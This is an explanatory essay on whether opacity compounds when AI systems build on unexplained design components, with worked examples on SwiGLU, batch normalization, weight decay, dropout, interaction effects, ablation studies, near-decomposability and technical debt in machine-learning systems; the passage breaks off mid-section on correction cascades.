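# Does opacity compound when AI designers build on unexplained parts made by earlier AI designers?

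## What an unexplained component is, and what it means to build on one

Present-day AI systems are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on data. Before training, designers choose the arithmetic, the data and the procedure that adjusts the weights. Engineers often keep a choice because it raised a test score, without knowing why it did. Human designers have always worked this way, but AI systems now make some of these choices too, and each AI designer starts from what the previous one left in place. *Compounding opacity* is the hypothesis that each unexplained part makes the parts built on it harder to explain, so that the difficulty grows faster than the number of parts.

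A *component* is any separable design choice in an AI system, such as an optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights), a layer type, a data filter, a training schedule, or a piece of code. A component is *unexplained* when people know that it improves results but have no tested account of why it does or when it would stop doing so.

### Unreadable weights and unjustified choices

People call AI opaque for two reasons. The first is that a large language model has billions of trained weights, and no engineer can follow the steps from a prompt to an answer as they happen. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, argues that this weakens a standard way of learning from accidents, reasoning back from the failure to its cause. The second is that nobody can explain why some design choices work. A layer may take one line of code that any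 programmer can read, and still nobody can say why networks learn better with it.

Compounding opacity is mainly about design choices that people can read but nobody can justify. In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Carter similarly separates the problem of seeing inside an AI model that does science from the problem of understanding its discoveries. The two problems are related. A design choice usually helps because of its effect on the weights during training, so better tools for studying weights could help explain designs.

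Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it. Whether a process is opaque can therefore vary between people and change over time. He called a process *essentially* epistemically opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. He thought most computer simulations were essentially opaque to humans because they involve too many computations, done too fast, for anyone to examine each one.

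Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objected that the definition leaves its main terms open. One can describe a climate simulation as a single computation that solves equations or as an enormous number of additions, and it is unclear which description gives the relevant elements or what knowing them would involve. He proposed instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This version suits design choices better, because a person can check every multiplication in a layer by hand and still not know why the layer helps.

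*Legibility* is the corresponding good quality in a design: how well a competent person, with reasonable time and tools, can say what the design does, why it works and when it would fail. It comes in degrees, and for a single component four grades of explanation are worth keeping apart:

1. **That it works.** Adding the component improves a measured result, and the improvement recurs when other people try it.
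2. **What it computes.** Someone can write down the operation exactly.
3. **Why that helps.** There is an account of the cause, and the account has survived a test that it could have failed.
4. **When it would stop helping.** Someone can name the conditions (a different scale, other data, a changed neighbouring component) under which the benefit would shrink or vanish, before trying them.

The code supplies the second grade with almost no effort, so it is easy to overrate how well anyone understands a component. Engineers sometimes also learn a few of its limits by trial without knowing the cause, but a list of past failures covers only the conditions somebody has tried.

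### Gated linear units

The best-known admission of ignorance in the field concerns the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A transformer contains feed-forward layers, each of which multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero (an operation called ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix: $\max(xW_1, 0)\,W_2$. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried layers that multiply the input by two matrices side by side, pass one result through a curve, and then multiply the two results together, number by number. With a smooth curve called Swish the layer is

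$$(\mathrm{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV)\,W_2$$

and goes by the name SwiGLU. It belongs to the family of gated linear units, or GLUs, so called because one of the two results acts as a gate that scales the other up or down.

To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer narrowed the gated layers from 3,072 units to 2,048, which offset the weights added by the extra matrix and left the size and amount of computation unchanged. On a task of filling in missing text, the error measure (log-perplexity, where lower is better) fell from 1.677 with the ordinary layer to 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with the similar GEGLU. Repeated shorter runs of the same design differed by about 0.01 or less. Most of the gain seems to come from the multiplication, since swapping ReLU for Swish without a gate gave 1.683, which is no improvement, while a gated layer with no curve gave 1.648.

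That clue doesn't explain why the component works, as Shazeer acknowledged when he wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". But the improvement was solid. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports a separate comparison in which GEGLU lowered the final loss from 1.865 to 1.807, and model families including PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen later used SwiGLU. For years the component remained at the second grade.

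Researchers have since proposed differing explanations. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, compares the curves that two kinds of layer can fit. An ordinary ReLU layer fits a curve with straight segments. A gated ReLU layer multiplies two linear expressions, so it fits the curve with pieces of parabolas, which follow a smooth curve more closely. For functions of one variable, Queiruga derived that doubling the number of weights should cut the error to a quarter in the ordinary layer and to an eighth in the gated one. His measurements came close to both rates. The advantage shrank with more input variables and disappeared on a data set of Californian house prices. He warns that the effect may not dominate in large models.

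*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the speed of training instead. The analysis uses a matrix that records how similarly each pair of training examples pushes the weights. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of this matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. In the worst case, each training step removes only a fraction $1/\kappa$ of the remaining error, so a small $\kappa$ means fast learning. For two-layer networks with $n$ random training examples of $d$ dimensions each, Lyu and colleagues show that $\kappa$ grows like $n/d$ without the gate and like $n/d^2$ with it. They also predict that the ungated network should lead early in training and the gated one should then overtake it, and they observed this in small networks. They found no sign that gating narrows the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

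Both accounts could be true, since one concerns how good a fit the network can reach and the other how quickly training gets there. They differ at the fourth grade. If gating only speeds up learning, an ungated network ought to catch up with enough extra training. If gating gives a better fit for the same number of weights, extra training will not close the gap, but the gap might close on a target with no smooth curves. Six years after SwiGLU came into use, the two accounts therefore lead a designer to different conclusions about when it will stop being worth using.

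### Batch normalization

SwiGLU entered the field without a story. Batch normalization entered with a good one, which turned out to be wrong, or at least not the main reason. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed an extra step inside the network. Training proceeds in small batches of examples. For each unit in a layer, the step takes the values $x$ that the unit produces across the batch, subtracts their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that the network learns along with its other weights:

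$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad y = \gamma\hat{x} + \beta$$

Applied to a leading image classifier of the time, the method reached the same accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps.

Every training step changes a network's earlier layers, and so changes the distribution of inputs that later layers receive. Ioffe and Szegedy called this *internal covariate shift* and argued that it forces later layers to keep readjusting. They said normalization removes much of this wasted readjustment by holding the mean and variance of the inputs steady. This explanation is plausible and easy to teach, and it became the accepted one.

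Three years later, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested directly whether steady inputs cause the benefit. If they do, making the inputs unsteady again should remove it. The researchers trained an image network with batch normalization and, right after each normalization step, added random noise whose mean and spread changed at every training step. This made the inputs to later layers less steady than in a network with no normalization at all. The noisy network still trained almost as well as it did without the noise, and much better than the network with no normalization. Adding the same amount of noise to the network with no normalization stopped it from training entirely.

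Because the mean and variance of the inputs might have been the wrong thing to measure, Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition closer to the original worry. They computed the direction in which a layer's weights should move, updated all the earlier layers, and computed the direction again. A larger difference between the two directions indicates more internal covariate shift. By this measure, networks with batch normalization had as much shift as networks without it, and often more. In a 25-layer linear network, the version without normalization had almost no shift, while in the normalized version the two directions were nearly unrelated. The normalized version still performed far better.

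In place of the old reason they offered a new one. Training works by measuring the slope of the error and taking a step downhill, which goes wrong if the slope changes abruptly within the length of the step. Santurkar and colleagues found that normalization makes the error surface smoother, so the measured slope stays accurate over a longer distance and larger steps become safe. Early in training, the slopes of the normalized network were more predictable by close to two orders of magnitude. They also proved a bound for a single normalization step placed after one layer:

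$$\|\nabla_{y}\widehat{L}\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|\nabla_{y}L\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf{1},\nabla_{y}L\rangle^2 - \tfrac{1}{m}\langle \nabla_{y}L,\hat{y}\rangle^2\right)$$

Here $L$ is the error without normalization and $\widehat{L}$ the error with it, $y$ holds one unit's outputs over a batch of $m$ examples, and $\hat{y}$ is the normalized version of $y$. The left side measures how steep the normalized surface is. Both subtracted terms are squares, so they can only lower the limit on steepness, and the factor in front lowers it further when $\sigma$ is larger than $\gamma$. Other normalization methods, which do not keep the input distributions stable, smoothed the surface and sped up training about as well.

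The smoothness account has held up better than the one it replaced, but one of its supporting lemmas has failed. The lemma held that normalization also gives training a better starting point, and Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, refuted it with a counterexample that needs only one neuron and three data points. The counterexample does not affect the noise experiments or the smoothness measurements, but Dannemann and Junike say that the mechanism is still not fully understood. It is also unclear whether networks need normalization at all. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced the related normalization layers of transformers with an S-shaped function, $\tanh(\alpha x)$, and matched or beat the performance of the originals.

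Teaching has moved more slowly than research. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, an introduction from November 2026, presents normalization as the way to resolve internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, a course text from the same year, treats the two accounts as complementary and the smoothness account as more directly testable. For three of the eleven years since batch normalization was introduced, most people who used it would have said they knew why it worked. The first two grades are now secure for batch normalization, the third is partly filled, and the fourth is patchy.

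### Building on top

Both histories are about one component at a time, and the researchers who made progress took care to isolate it from the systems in which people use it. Santurkar and colleagues left out residual networks, a popular design with shortcut connections between layers, because those seemed to bring several of the same benefits as batch normalization and would have made the comparison less clear. Lyu and colleagues proved their result for two-layer networks, and Queiruga worked mostly with a single variable.

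That is harder in a stack. A *stack* is a set of components in which designers chose and tuned the later ones with the earlier ones already in place. A *generation* is one round in which an AI designer produces a successor to the current system. Each generation can add one or more layers to the stack.

Take batch normalization and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Ioffe and Szegedy found that normalization permits much higher learning rates. Suppose a later designer exploits this and settles on a high one. Someone then wants to know what normalization contributes, and performs an *ablation*: remove the component, train again, measure the difference. The result may be a collapse. But part of the collapse comes from a learning rate that only ever suited the normalized network, and to separate the two the researcher has to tune the learning rate afresh for the network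 without normalization. With a third component tuned to both, there is more to retune. (Batch normalization also alters what weight decay, a penalty on large weights, does to training.)

SwiGLU is a smaller example. Its gate keeps growing as its input grows, a feature that designers now inherit by default. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) suppressed this feature in trained networks of 9 million and 30 million parameters, and quality fell at both sizes. This shows that networks trained with the feature depend on it, but not that a network trained without it from the start would be worse.

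If ten designers each add a different component to the same well-understood baseline, ten research groups can study the components in parallel, each in a system with no other unexplained parts, and a mistake about one doesn't affect the work on the other nine. If the components are stacked instead, the tenth was chosen because it improved a system that already contained the other nine. It may help only because it corrects a side effect of the fourth. In that case, no one can explain why the tenth helps until someone understands the fourth, and a false belief about the fourth, of the kind people held about batch normalization, will carry over into the explanation of the tenth.

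This contrast is less clear-cut in real engineering. Human designers also build on unexplained parts, and any modern transformer contains several that people tuned together. Later components also need not depend on earlier ones. If the tenth component would have helped just as much on the bare baseline, being added tenth doesn't make it harder to explain. How often later components do depend on earlier ones is an empirical question, and much of the case for or against compounding depends on the answer.

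A *kludge* is a part that works in its present setting but is inelegant, poorly understood and not derived from a principle, such as a constant added because training kept crashing without it. Not every unexplained component is a kludge. SwiGLU, for example, is unexplained but has a tidy formula. An unexplained part also need not be faulty. Carter notes that doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for some seventy years without fully knowing how it acts.

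### What "different in kind" could mean

The claim that a stack is harder to understand *in kind* than the same number of separate tricks could mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

In the mildest sense of compounding, the effort of explanation grows faster than the number of parts. Ten components form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so if every pair needed its own explanation, doubling the parts would more than quadruple the work. Interactions among larger groups of components could make the effort grow even faster. If only a few pairs matter, the effort stays roughly in line with the number of components. Faster growth is arguably still a difference of degree, but in practice it might determine how large a stack anyone has time to understand.

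A stronger claim is that there is a threshold beyond which people can no longer clear the backlog of unexplained parts. Suppose AI designers add five unexplained parts per generation and researchers can explain six, so the backlog stays empty. Suppose also that unexplained parts slow the research, and that a backlog of twenty cuts the researchers' output to four per generation. A single burst of new parts that raised the backlog to twenty would then leave it growing for good, even after the designers returned to their old pace. Separate tricks, which don't slow research on one another, can also pile up if they arrive faster than anyone explains them. But adding a researcher then helps just as much late as early, whereas past the threshold the same extra effort achieves less and less as the backlog grows.

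The strongest claim is that some explanations become unobtainable, so that a person could not learn the reason even with more time, better mathematics, unlimited experiments and the help of other AI systems. This applies Humphreys's idea of essential opacity to designs, but his grounds for it do not carry over easily. He based it on the number and speed of the computations in a simulation, whereas a list of design choices is short enough to read. He also allowed that a new mathematical technique could make an opaque simulation transparent by supplying an exact solution where only brute calculation had been available. Anyone who claims that the reasons behind a stack are unobtainable has to rule out a similar discovery for designs.

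## When explaining each part does not explain the whole

Whether the effort of explaining a system grows faster than its number of parts depends on how often one part changes what another does. Statisticians call this effect an *interaction* and measure it as the difference between the parts' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Geneticists call it epistasis.

Suppose an AI system scores 50 on some test, and two optional components, A and B, change the score as follows:

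| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 50 | 49 |
| **With A** | 54 | 57 |

On its own, A adds 4 points and B loses 1. If the two acted separately, the system with both would score 50 + 4 − 1 = 53. It actually scores 57, and the extra 4 points are the interaction:

$$57 - 54 - 49 + 50 = 4$$

An engineer who tried B on the bare system would discard it, but one who already had A in place would see B add 3 points and keep it. Both would have measured correctly, and no explanation of B that leaves out A can account for both results.

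The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, notes this when it applies the same formula. Suppose A doubles the speed of training, B triples it, and the two together multiply it by six. Starting from a speed of 1, the formula gives 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the interaction is zero. So some interactions vanish on the right scale, but finding that scale usually takes some understanding of the system.

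### From two components to twenty

For $n$ components, let $x_i$ be 1 if component $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The score of any configuration is then

$$f(x) = c_0 + \sum_i c_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,x_i x_j + \sum_{i<j<k} c_{ijk}\,x_i x_j x_k + \dots$$

Here $c_0$ is the score with nothing switched on, each $c_i$ is the effect of one component alone, and each $c_{ij}$ is the interaction of a pair. A triple effect $c_{ijk}$ is how much a pair's interaction changes when a third component is present. For the table above, the formula is $50 + 4x_A - x_B + 4x_A x_B$.

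Twenty components have 20 single effects, 190 pair effects, 1,140 triple effects and so on, up to one term that involves all twenty. Counting $c_0$, the formula has 1,048,576 terms, the same as the number of possible configurations. It can therefore reproduce any set of scores, so writing it down explains nothing. It becomes useful only if most of the terms are close to zero. If every term beyond the pairs is zero, the remaining 211 determine all 1,048,576 scores, and in principle 211 training runs are enough to find them.

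Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects because their estimates combine more scores, each with some random variation. If repeated runs of one design have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the estimate of a pair effect, which combines four scores, has a standard deviation of $2\sigma$. The estimate of a triple effect, which combines eight, has a standard deviation of about $2.8\sigma$.

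### What removing one part at a time misses

Researchers seldom run anything like 211 configurations. The usual ablation study removes one component, puts it back and removes the next, which takes 21 runs for 20 components. This works badly when two components are redundant. If either one is enough to stop training from crashing, removing just one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter in the published results. But training will crash if somebody later removes both to simplify the code.

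The effects of parts inside a trained network can combine in a similar way, although these parts are not design choices. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible ending is above 32. Disabling one early layer lowered the model's preference for sensible endings by 0.374, and disabling another lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 that the separate losses add up to. When only one layer was disabled, the other partly made up for it.

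Adding up the losses from single removals can also give too large a total. In the A/B example, the full system loses 8 points when A is removed and 3 when B is removed, which adds up to 11, but it loses only 7 when both are removed. The sum counts some points twice because they depend on having both components, so removing either one loses them.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a methods guide, accordingly warns that a clean ablation does not show that components are independent. Removing one component at a time is still standard practice, and automated researchers follow it too. *NanoResearch* (2026) describes an AI research agent with a library of stored rules for designing experiments. One rule is to remove exactly one component per ablation and never combine changes, on the ground that combining them makes it impossible to assign credit. The rule is reasonable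 for testing a single new idea, but an agent that always followed it would never discover a redundant pair.

Better designs exist and need not take many runs. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four components with 8 of the 16 possible configurations, chosen so that interactions between pairs of components cannot distort the estimates of each component's own effect. But the pair interactions stay mixed with one another, so the eight runs cannot separate the interaction of the first two components from that of the last two.

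### Weight decay after batch normalization

A score that doesn't add up is a sign of a more important problem, that adding a component can change why another one works. This can happen with weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each training step. The traditional explanation is that large weights let a network fit the quirks of its training data, so keeping them small gives a simpler function that does better on new data.

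That reason stops applying when somebody adds batch normalization. Halving all the weights of a normalized unit also halves its values, their average and their standard deviation, so the normalized result does not change. van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that shrinking the weights therefore cannot make the function simpler. Weight decay still improves these networks, however.

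His explanation starts by splitting the weights into a length $\alpha$ and a direction $w'$, so that $w = \alpha w'$. The output depends only on the direction. The slope of the error does depend on the length, and is $1/\alpha$ times as steep at $\alpha w'$ as at $w'$. Leaving aside the decay itself, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$\alpha w' \leftarrow \alpha w' - \frac{\eta}{\alpha}\nabla L(w')$$

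and dividing both sides by $\alpha$ gives

$$w' \leftarrow w' - \frac{\eta}{\alpha^2}\nabla L(w')$$

So the direction changes at an *effective learning rate* of $\eta/\alpha^2$. Halving the weights' length quadruples this rate. Without weight decay, the weights tend to grow during training, and learning slows towards a halt. Weight decay keeps the network learning by limiting the weights' length.

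van Laarhoven checked this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. He trained a small network with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and the test error was roughly constant wherever the theory predicted the same effective learning rate. When he reset the weights to length one after every step, the amount of decay almost ceased to matter.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, ran a more direct test on the related CIFAR-100 collection. They trained a normalized network without weight decay, but after each pass through the data they rescaled its layers to the lengths they had in a second network that did use decay. This rescaling changes the effective learning rate but not the predictions, and it reproduced almost the entire benefit of weight decay. When they applied decay to only some layers, most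 of the benefit came from the normalized ones, where the traditional reason cannot hold. Decay made no visible difference in the last layer, which was the only one without normalization and so the only one where that reason could still hold.

Zhang and colleagues also report accuracies with and without each component, so we can calculate the interaction. The figures below are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly. SGD is the basic optimizer, and Adam is a popular one that adjusts the step size for each weight.

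| Network and optimizer | Neither | Weight decay only | Normalization only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32, SGD | 85.47 | 86.63 | 86.13 | 90.65 | +3.36 |
| ResNet32, Adam | 84.43 | 87.54 | 89.46 | 90.61 | −1.96 |
| VGG16, SGD | 83.20 | 84.87 | 86.99 | 88.85 | +0.19 |
| VGG16, Adam | 83.16 | 84.12 | 88.45 | 88.72 | −0.69 |

In ResNet32 the two components strengthen each other with SGD and partly duplicate each other with Adam. The difference between those two interactions, 5.32 points, is a triple effect, and is larger than either pair effect. The exact values should be read with some caution, because the table has no error bars and Adam with normalization alone already reached 89.46, which left less room to improve. Still, someone who carefully measured the pair with one optimizer and assumed the result held for the other would have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues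 also tested a third optimizer, K-FAC, which estimates the curvature of the error surface. They found that weight decay helps K-FAC for yet another reason, which is that it stops a correction term from swamping the curvature estimate.

Weight decay kept improving results throughout, and its code stayed the same, so no one could have learned from test scores that the accepted explanation no longer held.

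### Dropout before batch normalization

Adding batch normalization to a network that used dropout often made it perform worse, which gave researchers a reason to investigate. During training, dropout switches off units at random so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. If it keeps a share $p$ of the units, it multiplies their values by $1/p$ to make up for the missing ones. After training, every unit stays on.

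The multiplication keeps the average value the same in training and in use, but it does not keep the variance the same. For a unit whose values have mean $c$ and variance $v$,

$$\text{variance in training} = \frac{c^2+v}{p} - c^2, \qquad \text{variance in use} = v$$

Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* that a batch normalization layer placed after dropout divides by the wrong number when the network is in use. The layer still uses the variance recorded during training, when dropout made it larger. If the mean is zero and dropout removes half the units, the variance in training is twice the variance in use, and the layer's outputs come out about 30% too small. The next layers work from these distorted inputs, and the distortion can grow with depth.

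In DenseNet, an image network with many layers, adding dropout before normalization layers raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 4.72% to 8.70%. Li and colleagues then ran the training data through the trained network again with dropout off, so that the normalization layers would record the correct variance. The error fell to 6.82% with the weights unchanged. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) had already used this repair in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*. It removed a little under half of the added error, so the wrong variance is one cause of the conflict but may not be the only one.

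The account also explains an exception that had puzzled people. Dropout and normalization work well together in Wide ResNet, whose layers have many more units side by side. Dropping half the units before a later layer in each block lowered the error from 3.97% to 3.81%. The mathematics predicts this, because the mismatch shrinks as layers get wider. It also yields the practical rule of putting dropout after the last normalization layer.

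This is a good result for anyone who hopes to keep stacks understandable. Three years after batch normalization appeared, researchers had identified a cause of the conflict and conditions under which the conflict fades.

### How much the components of real systems interact

Studies that examine many tricks together give a better idea of how typical these cases are. DQN is a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games by estimating how much future reward each move would bring. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six published improvements to DQN in one agent. On a scale where a human expert scores 100%, the median score over 57 games rose from 79% for DQN to 223% for the combined agent.

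They then removed the improvements one by one. Replaying the most instructive past moves more often and learning from rewards several moves ahead both proved crucial. Another improvement, the dueling network, separates the value of a situation from the advantage of each move. Adding it to an earlier version of DQN had raised the median from 117% to 151% under one way of starting the games, and from 110% to 117% under another. But removing it from Rainbow made no significant difference to the median.

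Double Q-learning, which corrects a tendency to overestimate future rewards, also mattered little. Hessel and colleagues suspect that a different component had already removed the problem. That component predicts how likely different rewards are, but only between −10 and 10. Actual rewards were often higher than 10, so the agent underestimated them instead. They add that double Q-learning might become important again if the range were wider.

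Rainbow's six components can be combined in 64 ways, and the ablation study tested seven of them. A full training run took about ten days on one graphics processor, so testing all 64 combinations on all 57 games would have taken roughly a hundred years of processor time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from Rainbow that improvements which repair different faults often complement each other, and that fits most of the six. It also mentions later work that found different interactions among the components on smaller test problems.

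Transformers depend on context more broadly. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* reports that, of dozens of published modifications tested in one shared codebase, most gave no meaningful improvement. The successful ones were mostly small changes, changes that made the model bigger or slower, or ideas that had originated in that codebase. The researchers asked the inventors of 12 modifications to check the new implementations, and all six who replied found them correct. The researchers also tried 25 more settings for the Universal Transformer, one of the designs that had failed. The best setting cut its error from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the plain transformer's 2.182.

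The researchers concluded that gains may depend heavily on details of implementation. If so, components are interacting with details that nobody had listed as components. But some of the original gains may have been luck or selective reporting, in which case those gains involve no interaction to explain. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeats the test with different modifications and an estimate of random variation, in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters (weights). Most of those modifications did not transfer either.

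The largest measured interaction comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measure a component's value by how much computation it saves, so a gain of 2× means reaching the same performance with half the computation. Starting from a small modern transformer, they replaced four components with older equivalents, one at a time. The four were SwiGLU, the type of normalization, the way the network represents word order, and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the four separate gains predicted a combined gain of 3.55×, but when they replaced all four at once, the measured gain was 1.33×.

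They explain the gap by analogy with putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run far worse there than in a Model T because nothing around it fits, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. But the size of the gap depends on the method. The 1.33× figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7×, which is much closer to the prediction.

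*IMU-1* (2026) reports a milder result from the opposite procedure, adding components to a baseline. Four changes to a small language model lowered its training loss by 0.020, 0.002, 0.013 and 0.012 when tried alone, a total of 0.047. Together they lowered it by 0.053, so for practical purposes their effects added up. The paper treats the surplus of 0.006 as a sign of synergy, but it may be noise. Repeated runs of the plain transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* had a standard deviation of 0.005. If the six IMU-1 runs used to calculate the surplus varied as much, independently of one another, the surplus would have a standard deviation of about 0.019.

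A part's effect can also depend on the size of the system. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage was 7.9× at one level of performance and 29× at a better one, and they extrapolate to about 77× at the amounts of computation common in 2017. This contradicts *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which described such growth as negligible. But the combined benefit of the four smaller components hardly changed with scale. The experiments stopped at 29 million parameters, so the extrapolations are shaky.

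Larger experiments also suggest that results depend on model size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports differences between architectures at 8 billion parameters that are almost invisible at 1.3 billion. For example, adding Canon layers, small components that mix information between neighbouring words, reduces the training data needed by about 30% at the larger size. Researchers who map interactions in small models to save computation may therefore miss some that appear only in large ones.

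*Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which a language model planned a series of edits to the weights of other trained models. When it planned and fitted each edit with the earlier ones already in place, the series raised perplexity, a measure of error, by 6.5 to 7%. When it fitted every edit on the original model and then applied them together, perplexity rose by 104 to 179%. The second procedure applied more edits (20 to 28, against 13 to 20), which accounts for some of the difference but probably not most of it. Edits that were acceptable separately did serious damage together. Building in sequence avoided this because each edit was fitted to the ones before it, so a late edit might not work if an early one were removed.

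### Near-decomposability

Someone who accepts all of these cases can still doubt that opacity compounds. Among twenty components, perhaps a dozen pairs interact strongly and almost no triples do. Researchers would then have to explain a dozen pairs as well as the twenty components, which is more work of the same kind. The pairs explained so far were also not very hard. Weight decay and dropout each took about a page of algebra and some well-chosen experiments, and the answers are now available to everyone.

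The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a general reason to expect this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. His example was a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Heat spreads quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. Over a few minutes, one can study a room as if the others didn't exist. Over a day, the other rooms matter only through their average temperatures, and one can ignore their individual cubicles.

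Dividing components into groups greatly reduces the number of effects to explain. Suppose twenty components form four groups of five. Even if every possible interaction inside a group matters, each group has only 31 effects to explain, or 124 in all, compared with more than a million without the grouping. Forty components in groups of five have 248. The effort therefore grows in proportion to the number of components, not counting the work of relating the groups to each other.

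The effective learning rate seems to be like room temperature in this sense. Batch normalization, weight decay, the learning rate and the optimizer affect one another in complicated ways, but much of their combined effect goes through that one quantity. Someone designing a data filter can probably ignore how the four produce it.

Evidence from yeast also gives Simon some support. Rojas Echenique, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues (2019), in *Modular epistasis and the compensatory evolution of gene deletion mutants*, deleted single genes from yeast and let 740 populations evolve for 500 generations. They had grouped the deleted genes by function, using earlier measurements of how yeast genes interact. How badly the deletion had hurt a population accounted for 46% of the variation in how fast it recovered, the gene's group for another 26%, and the particular gene for 16%. An overall measure of health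 and a rough grouping of genes therefore predicted most of the outcome, though the details of the individual gene still mattered.

The evidence so far suggests that components of AI systems interact often enough that explaining each one separately does not explain the whole system. But some interactions are weak, as in IMU-1, and the strong ones that researchers have explained occur within recognizable groups of components. It is much less certain whether most interactions involve only two components. Rainbow, IMU-1 and the study by Gundlach and colleagues each tested too few combinations to separate two-way interactions from three-way ones, and the only three-way interaction that can be calculated from the weight-decay figures is large.

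A bigger problem for the optimistic view is that the groups can change. Before batch normalization, weight decay belonged with the methods that prevent overfitting. Afterwards it belonged with the methods that control learning speed, and anyone who kept the old grouping would have looked for its interactions among the wrong methods. Near-decomposability keeps the work manageable only as long as new components mostly stay within one group, or somebody notices when they don't. A designer that selects components only by test score has no reason to prefer those that leave the groups intact.

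## Technical debt in machine-learning systems

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before AI systems designed anything. In 1992 Ward Cunningham, who had been building software for managing investment portfolios, compared releasing a first version of a program to borrowing money. Releasing early gets the product to customers sooner, and the programmers repay the loan by rewriting the code once they understand the task better. Until then they pay interest in the extra hours they spend working around code that isn't quite right. *Technical debt* is the extra work of changing a system later because people built it quickly.

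Cunningham thought a little debt was useful. Manas.tech's *hello technical debt world* (2025) quotes his worry that too much immature code makes a program "unmasterable" even while customers are happy with it. Programmers then specialize in ever narrower parts, and the product becomes inflexible.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, applied the idea of technical debt to Google's prediction systems, the kind that mark email as spam or choose which ads to show. They argued that such systems have all the ordinary debts of software, plus several that are hard to spot because they lie between pieces of code rather than inside any one piece. Several of the mechanisms they describe involve building on something that already exists. A hypothetical AI designer who tries changes and keeps any that raise the score can show what these mechanisms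 imply for a stack. This rule is cruder than good practice, but it isolates the effect of selecting by score.

### Entanglement

If a model has many input signals, changing one of them may shift the weight that training gives to all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and they extend it to learning settings, data selection and nearly every other adjustment. Over time, the interaction described in the previous section means that an engineer's measurement of what one component contributes can go out of date whenever a colleague changes a different one.

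Keeping the parts separate doesn't always help. Suppose three models vote on whether each of 100 emails is spam. Each model is wrong about 10 emails, but no two are wrong about the same email, so the majority is always right. An engineer then replaces one model with a better one that is wrong about only 5 emails. If one of the remaining models is also wrong about those 5, the majority now gets them wrong.

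The slogan is false as a universal law. *Equal Steps, Unequal Curvature* (2026) tests two adjustments to an optimizer in all four combinations. The adjustments lowered the error by 0.0038 and 0.0120 separately and by 0.0158 together, which is exactly the sum. The slogan is better taken as a warning, which applies equally to human and AI designers, not to assume that changes are independent without testing them.

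### Correction cascades

Suppose model 1 overestimates delivery times by 2 minutes. Another team needs accurate times but doesn't want to change model 1, so it trains model 2, which takes model 1's prediction as input and learns to subtract 2 minutes.

Later someone finds and repairs the fault in model 1. Model 1 now predicts 30, model 2 still subtracts 2, and the system predicts 28. The table gives the size of the system's error in minutes.

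| | Model 2 subtracts 2 | Model 2 removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Model 1 overestimates by 2** | 0 | 2 |
| **Model 1 repaired** | 2 | 0 |

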